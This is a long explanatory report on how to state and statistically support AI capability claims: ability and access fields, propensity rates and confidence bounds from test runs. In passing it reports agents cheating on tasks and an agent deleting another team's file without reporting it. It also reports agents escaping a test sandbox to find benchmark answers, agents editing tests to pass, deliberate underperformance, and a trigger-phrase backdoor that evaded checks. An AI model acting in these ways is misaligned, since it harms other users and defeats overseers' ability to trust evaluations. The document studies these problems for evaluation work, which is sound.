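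A capability envelope can't include a bare score, because scores depend on the set-up that produced them. The opening paragraph of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% without describing the set-up. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

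### What a user can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do X" from "a user can do X with the model" and leave the second for other work. Either can be true without the other. An inexperienced programmer might create malware with the help of a model that couldn't create it alone. A model might also give experts excellent answers while novices fail to ask the right questions or act on the answers.

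*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a claim about users. At the time, leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, without human guidance, to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging success didn't know who had used a model.

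The main measure was completion of all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

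The group with models did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave modest help at most, but it doesn't prove that they gave none.

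The gap between benchmark and laboratory results seems to have come from both the models and their users. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, they often produced incorrect genetic sequences and named the wrong materials, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

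A claim about users fits the six-part form if the operating conditions describe the users as well as the software. But the trial also shows that a success rate alone doesn't measure what the model adds. If an envelope stated only that 5.2% of novices with a model completed the core tasks, a reader might credit the model with successes that the internet group matched without one. A claim about what the model adds needs a comparison group, and its threshold should apply to the difference or ratio between the two groups' success rates.

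## What the statement would list, and in what vocabulary

The six parts of an ability claim are most of what a capability envelope needs. The rest of the file identifies the system, lists what it can reach, and gives readers a way to check the claims. Here is a short YAML version for the invented coding agent, with made-up names and numbers.

```yaml
subject:
  model: coder-3.1, hash 9f2c
  scaffold: repo-agent-2.4, hash 41be
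conditions:
  standard: {tools: [editor, test-runner], user: staff engineer}
  security: {tools: [editor, test-runner, debugger], user: security expert}
ability_claims:
  - task_class: shop-issues-v2
    conditions: [standard]
    budget: {minutes: 60, attempts: 1}
    direction: at_least
    threshold: 0.50
    confidence: 0.95
    evidence: run-0412    # fixed 171 of 300 issues
  - task_class: published-flaws-v1
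    conditions: [standard, security]
    budget: {minutes: 240, attempts: 1}
    direction: at_most
    threshold: 0.05
    confidence: 0.95
    evidence: run-0413    # 0 of 100 attacks worked in each set-up
access_claims:
  read: [shop-repo]
  write: [shop-repo/agent-branch]
  execute: [sandbox-7]
  network: none
  anything_else: denied
exclusions: [languages other than Python, mobile apps]
expires: 2027-03-31
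signer: Example Software Ltd, key 77ab
```

### Why each field is there

The subject field covers both the model and the scaffold because a change to either can change the results. A version name alone doesn't reliably identify a system, since a developer can alter the system without renaming it. The hashes let a program detect such a change, provided that something reliable reports which software is running.

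Each task class points to a versioned file with the rule for drawing tasks and the test for success. Without the version, someone could add easier issues to the set without visibly changing the claim. The operating conditions have their own block so that several claims can share them. The upper-bound claim covers a set-up with a debugger and an expert user. This is more help than the agent will normally have, but a limit on a dangerous ability should hold even with a determined user.

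The evidence field should link to the result of every run. The comment "171 of 300" is for human readers, and a program should recount the successes itself. The program could then also apply a stricter criterion for success, for example if someone later finds that the agent passed some tests by editing them.

The access claims end with a default, "anything else: denied", because a list of permitted resources limits the agent only if the list is complete. Ability claims need to default to "untested" instead. This file doesn't mention database queries, so a reader should conclude that nobody tested whether the agent can write them, not that it can't.

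Exclusions mark gaps in testing that a reader might otherwise overlook. The 300 issues were all in Python, so the 50% figure doesn't extend to Java. Excluding Java doesn't imply that the agent would fail at it. If testers had tried Java and the agent had failed, that result would belong in an upper-bound claim with its own evidence.

The expiry date keeps the file from remaining valid after its tests are out of date, and the signer is whoever is responsible for its claims. A valid signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the claims may still be wrong.

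### What a system can do and what it tends to do

None of these fields covers how the agent tends to behave. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

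All three models can cheat, since all three sometimes do. They differ in propensity, meaning what a system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For an ability, the probability of success rises with the system's level $\theta$ and falls with the task's difficulty $b$:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

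where $a$ sets how sharp the change is. More ability always helps. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure, so success requires a level between two limits, $b_l$ and $b_u$:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10, although either could do the arithmetic. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. Propensity and ability together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone.

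Cheating is a simpler case because less is always better, so the claim only needs an upper limit, such as "cheats in at most 1% of runs on this set of scenarios".

Such claims are worth including because ability and access alone don't determine what a system does. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, describes how a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents needed skill and a way out, but they also had to be inclined to use them. Cheating also undermines the ability claims, because an agent that finds the answers gets credit for problems it didn't solve.

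But a measured propensity is unreliable evidence. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%, but a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than that. The measured rate also depends on how much cheating the monitor catches. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an agent as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules prohibit. A language model reviews each run, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. A lower bound can't establish that an agent cheats "at most" so often.

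Propensity claims therefore belong in a separate block of the envelope that names the scenarios and the detector. They should never serve as evidence for an upper bound on ability, because a system that rarely attacks other computers may still be very good at it.

### What published formats can express

van Bussel (2026), in *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)*, proposes a format with much of this structure. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Individual Internet-Drafts are proposals, not adopted standards. This one expires on 27 December 2026.

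An ACPM profile pairs the name of each capability, such as "memory.vector", with one of four support levels: native, emulated, partial or none. "None" means that the capability is known to be absent, while a missing entry means that nobody has assessed it. The levels suit features that a product either has or lacks, but not skills, because "native" support for repairing software could mean that the agent fixes 10% of bugs or 90%.

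*TessIndex*, the proposed identity system for agents and tools, comes closer because each capability comes with a test. Its core record also includes an average success rate collected from live work. But the rate combines all the agent's workflows, so it can hide the kinds of work the agent usually fails at.

| What an envelope needs | ACPM | TessIndex |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, vendor and version, plus a list of models | Permanent identifier and version |
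| Ability | Support level, with no success rate | Interface, constraints, sample subtasks and a test |
| Threshold and confidence | No field | No core field, though a test could contain a pass mark |
| Access | Tool protocols, type of isolation and network policy | Protocols, endpoints and linked services |
| Evidence | Optional link for trust claims | Test result, with proof on a blockchain |
| Expiry | Only for an attestation | No core field, but a record can become "revoked" |
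| Signer | Optional signature | Verified creator, who authorises updates |

Neither format has a field for "succeeds in at most 5% of attempts". ACPM's standard fields can record that a sandbox has no network connection, but they can't limit an agent to one branch of one repository. An ACPM profile can also declare the highest of five trust levels without any evidence, and van Bussel, who wrote ACPM, describes the contents as "Claims, not contracts". Adding the missing fields to either format would be fairly easy, but deciding what to write in the field for the task class is much harder.

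### Rating tasks by what they demand

The claim "can write software" covers everything from a ten-line script to an operating system, so no test could settle it. A claim about a fixed test set, such as "shop-issues-v2", can be tested, but a customer with different issues can't tell whether the result applies to them. A common vocabulary for tasks would help connect broad claims to specific test sets.

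*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ADeLe to place tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale has a rubric that defines levels from 0 to 5 and above. A puzzle about a character's false belief might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

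The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample to check its ratings. Their average agreement was 0.83 on an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86.

To profile a model, the researchers run it on the rated questions and take one scale at a time. At each level $l$, they keep only the questions that demand no more than $l$ on every other scale, so that the chosen demand dominates. They then fit a curve to the success rates:

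$$P(\text{success at level } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(l-\theta)}}.$$

A model's ability, $\theta$, is the question level at which it succeeds half the time. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues calculate an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge for Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Ability depends much less on the mix of questions than an ordinary benchmark score does.

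Profiles help explain results that seem to conflict. One DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where a typical question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 in those three abilities, but only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

The researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to forecast its results on individual questions. Each predictor used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The forecasts were scored by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure.

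| Test questions | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These forecasts are useful, but they are weakest on unfamiliar work, where they matter most for an envelope. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of forecasts that were right. On left-out tasks, the preprint gives an AUROC of 0.85. The forecasts also come from predictors trained on each model's results, so an envelope that listed only the 18 abilities would support rougher forecasts.

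Errors in GPT-4o's ratings carry over into the forecasts. If it rates a task too low, the forecast will be too optimistic, and no check on the tested model's answers will reveal the mistake. The set also has few good questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the whole set correctly, so measuring stronger models will require harder questions. Ability scores above 5 rest partly on an assumption, because the fitted curve gives half its total weight to an artificial point with zero success at level 20. The scales also leave out images, robotics and navigation.

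Levels are hard to interpret outside the rubrics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes recalibrating them against human success rates. If a share $p$ of the world's population could answer a question, the question's level would be $-\log_B p$. With $B = 10$, a question that one person in a thousand could answer would be at level 3. These levels are easier to interpret, but the method uses a language model to help estimate $p$ from the results of whoever happened to take the test.

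For the coding agent, ADeLe ratings would work best as labels on the task class. A customer could rate their own issues and see whether they were harder than the 300 in the test. The ratings would be less useful for the upper-bound claim, because a model with an ability of 4 still solves some level-5 tasks, and even a few successes may be too many if the task is dangerous.

### Learning a description by questioning the agent

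Symbolic descriptions are far more precise, but so far they work only in small worlds. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a café robot that accepts the command "pick-item". A user who knows only the command's name can't tell when it works or what it does. The paper's algorithm learns both by giving the robot instructions and observing the results, without access to the robot's internal workings.

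The finished description has preconditions and effects. The robot's arm must be empty, its battery charged, and the robot and the item in the same place. If so, there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability 0.7, the robot ends up holding the item.
- With probability 0.2, it loses its charge.
- With probability 0.1, nothing changes.

The algorithm builds this description one fact at a time. For an action to work, a fact such as "the arm is empty" may have to be true, may have to be false, or may not matter. To decide between two of these options, the algorithm looks for an experiment that would turn out differently under each. For instance, the robot could try to pick up a can while already holding a plate. If it never manages this in repeated runs, the algorithm discards the option that it doesn't matter whether the arm is empty. It works out the action's effects in the same way,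 then estimates the probability of each outcome from how often it occurred.

Choosing experiments matters because there are many possible descriptions. Each of the robot's three commands could have any of the five kinds of fact in its vocabulary as a precondition or an effect. By a rough count, that makes 30 three-way choices, or about 200 trillion combinations. Verma and colleagues prove that their method converges on the correct description under stated conditions. In tests on several simulated agents, it learned more accurate descriptions from fewer samples than earlier methods did, and the descriptions carried over to larger environments.

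An envelope could use such a description almost unchanged. The preconditions are operating conditions, and 0.7 is a success rate. A complete description would also support upper bounds, because any outcome missing from it would be impossible. But completeness is hard to establish by experiment, because an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 will probably not appear in 100 runs.

This version of the method needs a list of commands. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) describes an earlier version that finds capabilities nobody has named. In its example, an agent plays a game through keystrokes, but a user wants to know whether it can defeat a monster. The algorithm gives the agent random tasks, translates what happens into the user's terms, and treats each change as a candidate capability. It then questions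 the agent to fill in the details. One result reads, roughly, "if the player is next to a living monster, the player can defeat it". In a user study, people found such descriptions easier to understand than lists of keystrokes.

Both methods assume that the observer can see the whole state of the world and already has a true-or-false test for every fact that matters. The 2021 version also requires every action to have a single, predictable result. A repository partly meets these assumptions. A program can check whether the tests pass or a branch exists, so the method might describe what the coding agent's tools do. But there is no general test for whether the code is correct, which is usually what the customer wants to know.

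### Mapping a domain with ontologies

An ontology is a formal, machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and the relationships between them. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) use one ontology for the subject of a test and another for the testing process. Domain experts build the subject ontology and can adapt it to local facts, for example by filling in a general ontology of vaccine education separately for Senegal and Peru. The process ontology stays fixed so that results remain comparable.

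One example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. "Do not increase transmission risk" is too vague to check, so experts break it into criteria that a reader can mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" from a single response. One criterion requires the chatbot to ask about vaccination status if the user hasn't stated it. Another requires any answer about public transport to explain how measles spreads. Experts also weight the criteria by how much harm a failure would do.

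The weights make coverage measurable. Suppose the vaccination criterion has a weight of 6, the transport criterion 3, and a rule against discussing other diseases 1. A test that never raises public transport covers 70% of the declared scope by weight. Reporting this figure guards against a common exaggeration, in which a developer claims good results in "patient care" after testing mostly questions about medical records.

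But 70% is a share of what the experts wrote down. If they forgot about pregnant patients, a test could reach full coverage without including any. The criteria also describe how a system should behave rather than how well it can perform, so what Hollek and colleagues call an "operational envelope" is closer to a specification than to a capability envelope. For the coding agent, an ontology would be most useful for defining the task class by language, type of bug and part of the shop's software, but the success rates would still have to come from tests.

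### Tasks that nobody listed

ADeLe can rate a new task once someone thinks of it, but using any of these vocabularies doesn't guarantee that people have thought of every task that matters. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to automate the search for new tasks. One model invents a task and a way to score it, and another attempts it. The program keeps tasks that differ enough from those it already has.

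With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. Some failures were surprising. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but left "dog" in place. About a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new at the end, so the list was incomplete, and it covers a model that is now old.

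People who reviewed the tasks judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automated scores agreed well with human judgements overall, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). Automated search can therefore suggest entries for an envelope at about ten cents a task. However, its scores were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks, and an upper bound on a strong model would depend most on those tasks.

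## What a number of test runs can support

The coding agent's file contains a result, 171 of 300 issues fixed, and a claim, that the agent fixes at least 50% of such issues. A program needs a rule for deciding whether the result supports the claim, and the usual one is to find the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result and compare it with the 50% threshold. Comparing the observed 57% with 50% isn't enough, because an agent with a true rate below 50% could have reached 57% by luck.

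### From counts to bounds

If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent runs, the chance of exactly $k$ successes is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

After $x$ successes, the 95% lower bound $L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more successes would occur 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound $U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}L^k(1-L)^{n-k}=0.05, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}U^k(1-U)^{n-k}=0.05.$$

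Statisticians call these exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bounds. Whatever the true rate is, a lower bound calculated this way exceeds it in at most 5% of tests. Software can compute $L$ as the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $x$ and $n-x+1$. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing tool for AI agents, passes an agent only when such a lower bound is above the threshold.

If the coding agent fixes 150 of 200 issues, $L$ is 0.6945. The test therefore supports "at least 69%" but not "at least 70%", although the agent fixed 75%.

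With no successes at all, the second equation reduces to $(1-U)^n = 0.05$, so

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Result | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 171 of 300 issues fixed | At least 52.1% |
| 150 of 200 issues fixed | At least 69.5% |
| 0 of 100 attacks worked | At most 3.0% |
| 0 of 300 attacks worked | At most 0.99% |
| 1 of 300 attacks worked | At most 1.57% |
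| 0 of 29,956 attacks worked | At most 0.01% |

Both claims in the agent's file pass, since 52.1% is above 50% and 3.0% is below 5%. Bounding the rate of a rarer event takes more runs. The bound of 1 in 10,000 in the last row takes about 30,000 clean runs.

A single unwelcome result also weakens the bound that a set of runs can support. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) certifies a lower bound on how often a language model reads an input of about 43,700 events without a mistake. With 299 flawless inputs, the bound is just above 99%. One failure among the 299 lowers it to 98.4%, and a test that allows one failure needs 473 inputs to reach 99%. The same numbers apply to an upper bound of 1% on how often a system succeeds, with successes counted in place of failures.

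Small tests often miss rare abilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would still get through 520 test prompts without doing so 59% of the time. No number of runs makes up for testers who fail to bring out a model's best performance, or for a model that holds back on purpose.

### Why a small rate isn't "cannot"

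At 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

If $n$ clean runs are the only evidence, the true rate could be as high as the upper bound $U$, and someone who makes $m$ attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.05^{m/n}$. After 300 clean runs, that probability is 26% for 30 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A tester would need about 5,840 clean runs to claim that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success.

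The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the agent always succeeds on 1% of software flaws and never on the rest, an attacker gains nothing by retrying the same flaw but can still try others.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models. From these runs, they estimated the chance that a model gets at least one of 16 runs on a family (four per prompt) right, and the chance that it gets all 16 right.

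| Model | One run | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single run, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 runs had to be right. So "the model can do this" is almost always true if one success is enough, but noticeably less often true if a company needs every answer to be right.

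If the runs had been independent, the best five models would have averaged about 60% on the strict measure. They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% with one try at a prompt and only 97.9% with four, so when it failed a prompt once, it nearly always failed it again. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score rose much more with extra tries, from 68.7% to 83.6%.

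Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made at least one model fail, so these rates don't describe everyday use. A random sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores.

### Runs that aren't independent

Correlated results make a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the 300 attempts at the coding agent's dangerous task consist of ten attempts at each of 30 flaws. If the ten attempts at each flaw always ended the same way, the tester would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

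Most tests fall between these extremes. The design effect measures how much the correlation inflates the variance of an estimate:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 attempts are worth about 158 independent ones and the upper bound is roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate for binomial bounds, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between clusters. For this example, such a model gives 1.4%.

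The correlation can be much stronger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and answers to questions on the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for the correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

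A report also has to specify what counts as one run. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users would want to know the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

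### Tasks, grading, leaks and stopping

The test tasks must come from the population named in the claim. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a hypothetical image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the mix measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but a larger sample with the same mix would only make each more confident in the wrong number. Wiesbrock proposes adding the probability of each kind of case to an ontology, so that testers can draw a representative sample or reweight old results. For a coding agent, someone would have to estimate how often each kind of bug occurs. Estimating these probabilities is even harder for a claim about misuse, because attackers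 choose their tasks.

Grading errors change the bound directly. If ten of the coding agent's 150 accepted fixes were wrong, the lower bound would fall from 69.5% to 64.2%. An upper bound will be too low if the grader misses successes. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 runs with no recorded successes support an upper bound of about 1.2%, not 1%. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) checked 200 of its automatic grader's verdicts and found that people agreed with 93% of them. Correcting the wrongly accepted successes moved some bounds by up to five percentage points, more than many extra runs would.

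Models may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends abandoning a popular coding benchmark partly because its problems have leaked into training data. A model that remembers a solution can succeed on that task without being able to fix similar bugs, so its results no longer support a lower bound on its success rate for new bugs. Kelly and colleagues guard against leaks by keeping 432 of their 544 prompts private. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

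Finally, testers mustn't stop just because the results look good. An agent that succeeds at the dangerous task 2% of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of going 300 runs without a success. But a tester who restarts the count after every success will eventually get 300 such runs in a row, after about 21,400 runs on average, and could then report "0 of 300". A milder version is to check the interval after every run and stop at the first favourable result. In a simulation in *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), this practice gave false positives 61% of the time.

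The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Testers who want to stop early can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. These intervals are wider, but they stay valid no matter when the tester stops. Li and colleagues list what an outsider needs to recheck such a claim, including the stopping rule, the interval's settings and every outcome up to the stopping point. An envelope's evidence field could link to this record.

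### Many claims at once

The more claims an envelope makes, the more likely it is that a false one passes by luck. If an envelope made 20 false claims and each had a 5% chance of passing, one would pass on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 claims, leaving 0.25% for each. A claim that a rate is at most 1% then requires 597 clean runs instead of 299, and 150 fixes in 200 attempts support a lower bound of 65.5% instead of 69.5%.

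*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses this correction to certify upper bounds on two error rates of a language model that can decline to answer. It allows a 10% total chance that a bound is wrong, 5% for each. For one small model, no errors in 41 cases gives an upper bound of 7%, and no errors in 22 cases gives 13%.

The correction must cover every claim tested, not just those in the file. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, adjusts for all the comparisons in an analysis, including any its user might prefer to leave out.

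A single claim that requires several tests to all pass needs no correction for multiple testing. The coding agent's upper-bound claim covers two set-ups, each tested with its own 100 runs. If the true rate in either set-up is above the claimed bound, that set-up's test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that both tests pass is also at most 5%.

### A certification scheme for regulators

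All these calculations take the threshold as given. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators should set it, because how much failure to accept is a question of values. In their scheme, an authority first publicly sets an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer or an outside body then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if the bound is no higher than $\delta$, and it must be tested again after any material update.

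The second stage uses a method called RoMA, which makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the system would make a mistake. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

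Levy and Perl's main example is a car's emergency braking system, with $\delta = 10^{-9}$ per hour of operation, a figure borrowed from aviation. They divide this allowance between glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. This is a worked illustration, not the certification of a real system. They also cite an experiment on small collision-avoidance networks, in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours.

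That accuracy is far too low for a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. For $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, it requires about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. The exact binomial bound would require about 4.6 billion runs without a failure. The braking test starts from images that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures how stable those answers are, not how often the system misses a pedestrian in the first place.

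For language models, the scores often aren't normally distributed when the alterations are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then fails. The estimates can still be good; in one comparison, RoMA gave 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, so their certificate could support a lower-bound claim about reliable performance but not an upper-bound claim about misuse. Their most useful idea for an envelope is to have someone other than the developer set the threshold before testing starts.

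### The "competence envelope"

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, use a similar name for a different object. Their competence envelope is the set of operating conditions $\omega$ under which both a model's predictions and its explanations are good enough:

$$C = \{\omega : R(\omega) \ge r_0 \text{ and } F(\omega) \ge f_0\}.$$

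Here $R$ is the reliability of the predictions and $F$ is how faithfully the explanations reflect the model's computation. The conditions vary along four dimensions: changes in the data over time, scarcity of data, contamination and limited computing resources. An existence result shows that, if the reliability guarantee holds and both measures change continuously, the envelope includes normal conditions and some region around them, but it doesn't show how large that region is.

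In the main experiment, a simple model predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages people would forward most. It gave a set of possible answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time. When the model was trained on January's messages, its sets included the right answer 93% of the time in January but 82% in May. Explanations became less stable when the researchers cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300. Both patterns also appeared with 36,642 Reddit posts. A certificate from January would therefore have been wrong by May, however many January messages the testers had used.

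Their central theorem is more troubling for anyone who relies on test runs. If two models differ only in how they respond to a feature that never appears in the test data, their test results will be identical, but they may behave very differently once the feature appears. More runs from the same source won't reveal the difference. The binomial bound is still correct for that source, but it doesn't apply to inputs outside it.

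Shakhovska and colleagues argue that testers should therefore also examine how a model reaches its answers, but their evidence for this remedy is mixed. In one experiment, they planted a cue in the Telegram training data that made the model predict heavy forwarding. The attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on matching test data improved. Their measure of change in the explanations rose with the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the 0.20 limit they had used to draw the envelope. They also planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack eventually worked every time, but neither the ordinary tests nor the check on explanations detected it, because the test inputs never contained the phrase.

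## Why upper bounds on ability are hard to prove

According to the coding agent's file, the agent turns a published software flaw into a working attack in at most 5% of attempts. The evidence is 100 failures in each of two set-ups, which is good evidence about those set-ups, but an attacker may use a third, with a better prompt or a scaffold that nobody has written yet.

### Why failures don't add up to "cannot"

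An upper-bound claim covers every set-up $c$ in a stated set $C$, so in the notation used earlier it is a limit on the best of them:

$$\max_{c \in C} r(T,c,b) \le \theta.$$

Testers can try only a smaller set $C'$, and the best result in the smaller set can't exceed the best in the larger one:

$$\max_{c \in C'} r(T,c,b) \le \max_{c \in C} r(T,c,b).$$

Each new set-up either raises the best success rate found so far or leaves it unchanged. That rate is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and testers can't tell from their results how close the two are. An agent that always fails in 100 set-ups could still exceed the claimed upper bound in the 101st.

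Testing every way of setting up a system isn't practical. Ten prompts, five scaffolds, four sets of tools and three methods of further training make 600 combinations, or 180,000 runs at 300 runs each. Even then, the testers would have covered only the prompts and scaffolds they had thought of.

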